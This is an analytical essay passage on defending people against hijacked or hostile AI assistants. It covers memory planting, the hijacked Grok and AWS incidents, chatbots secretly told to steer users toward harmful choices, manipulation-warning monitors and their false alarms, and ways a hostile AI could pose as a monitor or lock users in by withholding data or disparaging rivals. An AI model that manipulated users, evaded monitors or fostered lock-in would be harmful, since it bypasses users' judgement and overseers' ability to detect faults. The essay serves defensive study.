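Some faults can't be repaired with a single fix. AWS withdrew the bad release of its assistant, but the code stayed on customers' computers until they updated. Microsoft can block new attempts to plant memories in its assistant, but it still advises users to review their stored memories and delete any they don't recognise, and it acknowledges that many wouldn't know how. No AI company controls what other people publish on the web.

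A memory planted in only one person's assistant may also go unnoticed. If an outsider altered the memory of one technician's assistant, her colleagues would see nothing unusual in theirs, so they couldn't warn her. An outsider who changed everybody's assistant would probably be caught fairly soon.

### Whether trust falls after a failure

As with impersonation, an outsider seems to gain more by hijacking an assistant the more people trust it.

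But more trust means more exposure only if security doesn't improve along with it. Suppose people are twice as likely to act on one assistant's advice as on another's, but outsiders are only a quarter as likely to get into the more trusted one because its provider is so careful. People who rely on the more trusted assistant will then act on half as much planted advice as people who rely on the other.

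Trust that follows performance should also fall after a failure, which would limit the damage from the next one. Grok's failure in May 2025 is the best test because it was so public. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, so some users had already been warned by May.

No published survey seems to have measured users' trust before and after any of these incidents. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges with Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, which includes the May incident, but it studied how people used Grok, not how the incident affected them. In that data, 77% of users asked Grok something only once. Because so many people never return anyway, someone who stopped trusting Grok in May looks the same in the data as someone who just tried it out.

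The closest measure comes from the book experiment. Only about a third of people had kept their book, and that share fell by 5 points when they learned that the chatbot had steered them, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book gave it up. The rest may simply have liked the book, so keeping it doesn't show that they still trusted the chatbot.

The researchers also told these people the whole truth, which rarely happens outside an experiment. A user whose assistant has a planted memory sees only normal-looking answers, so she has no reason to trust it less. If each steered conversation gave her an independent 22% chance of noticing, as the openly persuasive chatbot did, she would probably notice within three conversations. But if people who miss the steering once tend to miss it every time, most would never notice.

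Some evidence links trust to inattention. In *AI Watchdog*, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (−0.33). The first correlation is weak, with trust accounting for only about 5% of the variation in how often people complied. The researchers measured trust after the conversations, so people may have trusted the AI more because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

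A fall in trust could also do harm, because people need to be able to rely on a benign assistant again once its provider has repaired it after an outsider's hijack. A hostile AI could exploit this by making a hijack as obvious as possible, so that people stopped listening to the assistant's warnings. The provider might repair the software in an afternoon, but trust recovers poorly after deception, and users may not care who deceived them. Explaining who was responsible should help, just as corrections work better when they offer another cause for what happened. xAI gave such an explanation in February and again in May, when it was probably less convincing.

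## What protects people if their trust cannot be held in advance?

Attackers can copy or hijack a trusted assistant, so a technician needs protection that doesn't depend on her trust in it. Such protection could help her while a hostile message is arriving, prove who sent it, limit the damage she can do if she believes it, or keep it from reaching her.

### Help during the conversation

Inoculation comes before a hostile message and correction after it, but a benign AI could also point out manipulation during the conversation. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, suggests training AI systems to recognise arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true.

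*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool of this kind. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a warning that it could be manipulative. This group then saw tags on each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

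People without the tool moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3. The share of the distance to full belief that people moved, *k*, fell from about 0.24 to 0.05, a larger reduction than any of the short warnings and disclosures achieved.

The tool displayed the tactic that the chatbot had planned before writing each reply, but it wouldn't have access to a real attacker's plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers barely agreed with those of two researchers, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show how people would treat good advice while using the tool.

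*AI Watchdog* describes a tool that worked without seeing the chatbot's plans. A separate language model read each exchange and looked for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favouring a brand. The 150 participants were in five groups of 30:

| Protection | Steered recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
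| Warnings during the conversation, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same warnings, but people had to write a reply before continuing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a statistically clear difference. Half of the people without protection chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw these warnings. The groups were too small to show that this design is better than the other three.

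False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. Each person saw 28 replies, ten of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. In the group with dismissable warnings, the tool missed about 1.3 of the ten on average and raised about 4.1 false alarms on the other 18. If only one reply in 1,000 were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about 260 false alarms for every real one. *AI Watchdog* notes that people get used to repeated warnings, so most users would probably be ignoring them by the time a real one appeared.

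The tool is also one more system people have to trust. The same paper cites an experiment in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate information. The researchers kept the monitor separate from the chatbot, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the other. But a hostile AI could pose as the monitor, or reach the technician on an unmonitored call.

Even a perfect monitor leaves the decision to the user. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the tool lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than it lowered their plans to follow its advice. About 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues worry that such a tool could encourage people to keep talking to a manipulator when they would be safer leaving.

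### Proof of who is speaking

A digital signature lets people check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. The sender signs the message with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An AI company could sign its assistant's replies, and an AI agent acting for someone could sign its requests. An impostor could still copy the assistant's name and logo, but its messages would fail the check.

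A signature proves the origin of a message but not its quality. AWS released the outsider's code in an official version of its programming assistant, so a valid signature would only have confirmed that the compromised product came from AWS.

Other proofs aim to show that a user is human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential that people could use to prove this to a website without revealing who they are. A later design study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes the system's three parties: the user, an issuer that provides the credential, and the online service that accepts it.

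Credentials that prove someone is human grew out of "proof of personhood", which blockchain networks developed to stop one party from operating many false accounts. One such system recognises people by their irises and protects their privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. The European Union requires providers to identify their chatbots as AI, but that rule depends on the providers' honesty. A credential instead lets honest people prove that they are human.

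Credentials would be most useful against crowds of fake people, like those that put pressure on a software maintainer in AISI's test and probably in the XZ case. The voter model suggests that their effect on public opinion could be large. If 30 committed supporters of the benign side face 970 fake accounts, the benign side averages 3% support in the long run. If accounts need credentials and the hostile side can get only ten, that average rises to 75%.

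Personhood credentials would have done little to protect the employee at Arup. The fraudsters behind the fake video call were presumably people, so they could have held genuine credentials. The employee needed to know whether the caller was the chief financial officer, and a personhood credential hides its holder's identity. A hostile AI could also rent credentials from people or persuade them to lend theirs.

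### When one deceived person isn't enough

Another approach is to assume that the hostile AI will sometimes persuade someone, and to limit what that person can do alone. Suppose a transfer needs two approvers, and an attacker can deceive each of them 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the attacker deceives both in only 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05), even though neither approver has become harder to persuade.

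The same rule could reduce the attacker's 87% chance of getting past the 200 guards, but how much depends on whether the attacker can choose the second approver. If the guards work in 100 fixed pairs and both members of a pair have to agree, the chance falls to about 1%. If any two of the 200 can approve a release together, it falls only to about 60%, because the attacker can combine any two guards who give in.

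All these figures assume that the approvers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that both approvers of a transfer ask the same AI assistant for advice. In 4% of attempts, the attacker has taken over the assistant and uses it to deceive them both. In the remaining attempts, each approver independently has about a 1% chance of being fooled. Each still makes a mistake about 5% of the time, but the attacker now deceives both in about 4% of attempts, 16 times as often as before. Adding a third approver who uses the same assistant would hardly help.

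The theft from Bybit followed this pattern, because the approvers all relied on the same altered display. A benign AI could make such failures more likely just by being popular. If a company's approvers all check requests with the same assistant, they may all be relying on a single judgement. The company could require them to use different assistants, although those might share an underlying model, or have one of them telephone the requester on a number the company already has.

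Approvers also need a check they can realistically carry out. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. An approver who would have to redo an engineer's work before signing may sign without checking. Careful approvers will also block some honest requests. If each wrongly refuses 2% of them, two approvers will block about 4%.

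A delay protects people mainly by giving somebody else time to speak. A colleague might mention that the chief financial officer is on holiday, or a provider might discover that someone has tampered with its assistant. Waiting a day does little by itself to weaken persuasion. If 14% of the effect never fades and the rest has a half-life of 17 days, about 97% of the effect remains after one day. A delay therefore protects the technician much less if the hostile AI persuades her to keep the request secret, a tactic fraudsters often use.

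Some evidence suggests that interruptions help. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which security warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But in the paper's own experiment, making people write something before they continued had no clear benefit. It also cites a study of 373 psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three ways of forcing people to think first failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. A pause may need to bring in new information or another person, because someone who has already decided can just wait for it to end.

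Spending caps limit how much a fraud can take before somebody notices it. With a cap of HK$20 million a day per person, Arup would have lost a tenth of the HK$200 million if it had discovered the fraud within a day, and HK$140 million if it had needed a week to do so. Access could be limited in a similar way, for example with a password that opens one server for an hour. Neither kind of limit prevents harm that takes only one small action.

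The thefts from Arup and Bybit illustrate how such controls can matter and how they can fail, but two cases can't establish how much loss the controls prevent, and frauds stopped at the second approval rarely make the news. The controls also cover only decisions that an organisation can divide or delay. They can't protect a voter in a polling booth, or a widower whose AI companion persuades him to stop answering his daughter's calls.

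### Limits on who can reach people

Limits on access to audiences are meant to stop hostile messages before anyone has to judge them. A messaging service might let each account contact only 20 strangers a day. Reaching 10,000 people in a day would then take 500 accounts, and if every account needed a personhood credential, the hostile AI would need 500 people's credentials. But it could contact all 200 guards in one day with ten accounts. Such limits are therefore much better at stopping a mass campaign than an attack on a few well-placed people.

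AI companies can also restrict what their customers do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This could stop a propagandist who depends on OpenAI's service, but not a hostile system running its own copy of a small open model trained to persuade.

Laws could protect the channels that people already trust. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden suggests banning payments to make someone else's AI favour the payer, and preventing AI systems from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. He is warier of laws against blatant falsehoods, which could work well with fair judges and a high threshold but could also become political weapons. Christiano's reply that a majority can stop a hostile minority has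 the same problem.

People could instead choose their own limits by having an assistant filter what reaches them. Finnveden thinks this could be crucial against outside persuaders. He also worries that some people might ask their assistants to block views that they find reprehensible but that may be right, and so never be able to change their minds. Communities might also press their members to use such filters.

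### Should a benign AI try to keep people's trust?

Early trust is still valuable despite these defences. Finnveden thinks most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from people underestimating dangers that turn out to be real, so excellent, trusted advice could substantially reduce that risk. Trust takes time to earn, which is a reason to start building good institutions and tools now. He adds that whoever fills a niche first may gain a "semi-permanent advantage" over later alternatives.

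He also gives a reason to start before anyone knows what the systems will conclude. People may agree that a method is reliable while they still expect it to support their side. Once it contradicts them on a controversial subject, they have a motive to deny that it was ever reliable.

The same advantage could protect a bad system. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes "trust lock-in", in which a tool that doesn't deserve people's trust wins it early, then keeps it by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Even a mediocre product with ordinary commercial incentives could do this, without any malice. But the essay argues that holding back probably wouldn't help, because some tool will be first anyway. If the people most worried about lock-in refuse to compete, someone less careful may get there first.

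This is a good argument for arriving early with a trustworthy assistant, but it doesn't justify making that assistant hard to leave. A good record gives users a reason to stay, and they can still leave if the record gets worse. An assistant that withholds their data, exploits their loneliness or disparages its rivals keeps them whether or not it still deserves their trust. This wrongs users by bypassing their judgement, and it deprives the assistant's makers of one way to learn that something has gone wrong.

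A benign AI might argue that its users are safer with it than with whatever would replace it. This argument is only as strong as the evidence that the AI is benign. Suppose a hostile newcomer would win over 5% of users who were free to leave, and there is a 10% chance that the present assistant has an equally harmful fault that free users would notice and escape. Locking everyone in would then protect 4.5% of users on average but trap 10%. If the newcomer would still win over 5%, lock-in does more harm than good unless the developer is at least 95% sure that the assistant has no such fault.

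People also disagree about how a trusted assistant should use its influence. In a February 2026 interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, Robert Wiblin said that many people find it creepy for an assistant to weigh what they ask for against its own plan to improve them. MacAskill answered that AI systems could have some broad, uncontroversial "prosocial drives" and nudge people in ways they would approve of on reflection, but he did not want the systems to promote a particular moral view. He also pointed out that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion, and that people are likely to hand over more decisions as their trust grows.

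Assistants may influence people in ways nobody intended. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) cites research linking AI models to changes in people's political beliefs, choice of words and cognitive abilities. A user who trusts an assistant to edit her letters hasn't agreed to all of these changes.

### What AI companies promise

Two leading companies have published rules against some of the methods that would make an assistant hard to leave. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether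 the person has other support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good rather than because they feel compelled to.

OpenAI makes promises about its own motives as well as its models' behaviour. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes commitments to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not revenue, and never to deliberately use system messages to compromise objectivity in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT.

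These rules allow an assistant to earn lasting trust by being useful, but it can be hard to tell such trust from unhealthy reliance. Many of the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o would probably have endorsed their reliance on it, but months of conversation with the model may have shaped that judgement. If an assistant influences how someone judges her reliance on it, her approval is not independent evidence that the reliance is healthy.

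A promise also doesn't prove how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely the company's models follow it. A misaligned AI would have no reason to keep such promises, but it could easily repeat them to gain people's trust.

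Outside checks would give people better grounds for trust. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, so that evidence can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. In his 2024 essay, Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators could report how often an AI makes false statements, whether it tells different audiences contradictory things, and whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to it.

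Most people would still have to trust the evaluators, since few have the time or knowledge to check the work. Finnveden would like institutions with different political affiliations to do the verifying, so that more people have at least one they can trust. That would also make it harder to deceive all the evaluators at once, provided they don't all use the same AI for the evaluation.
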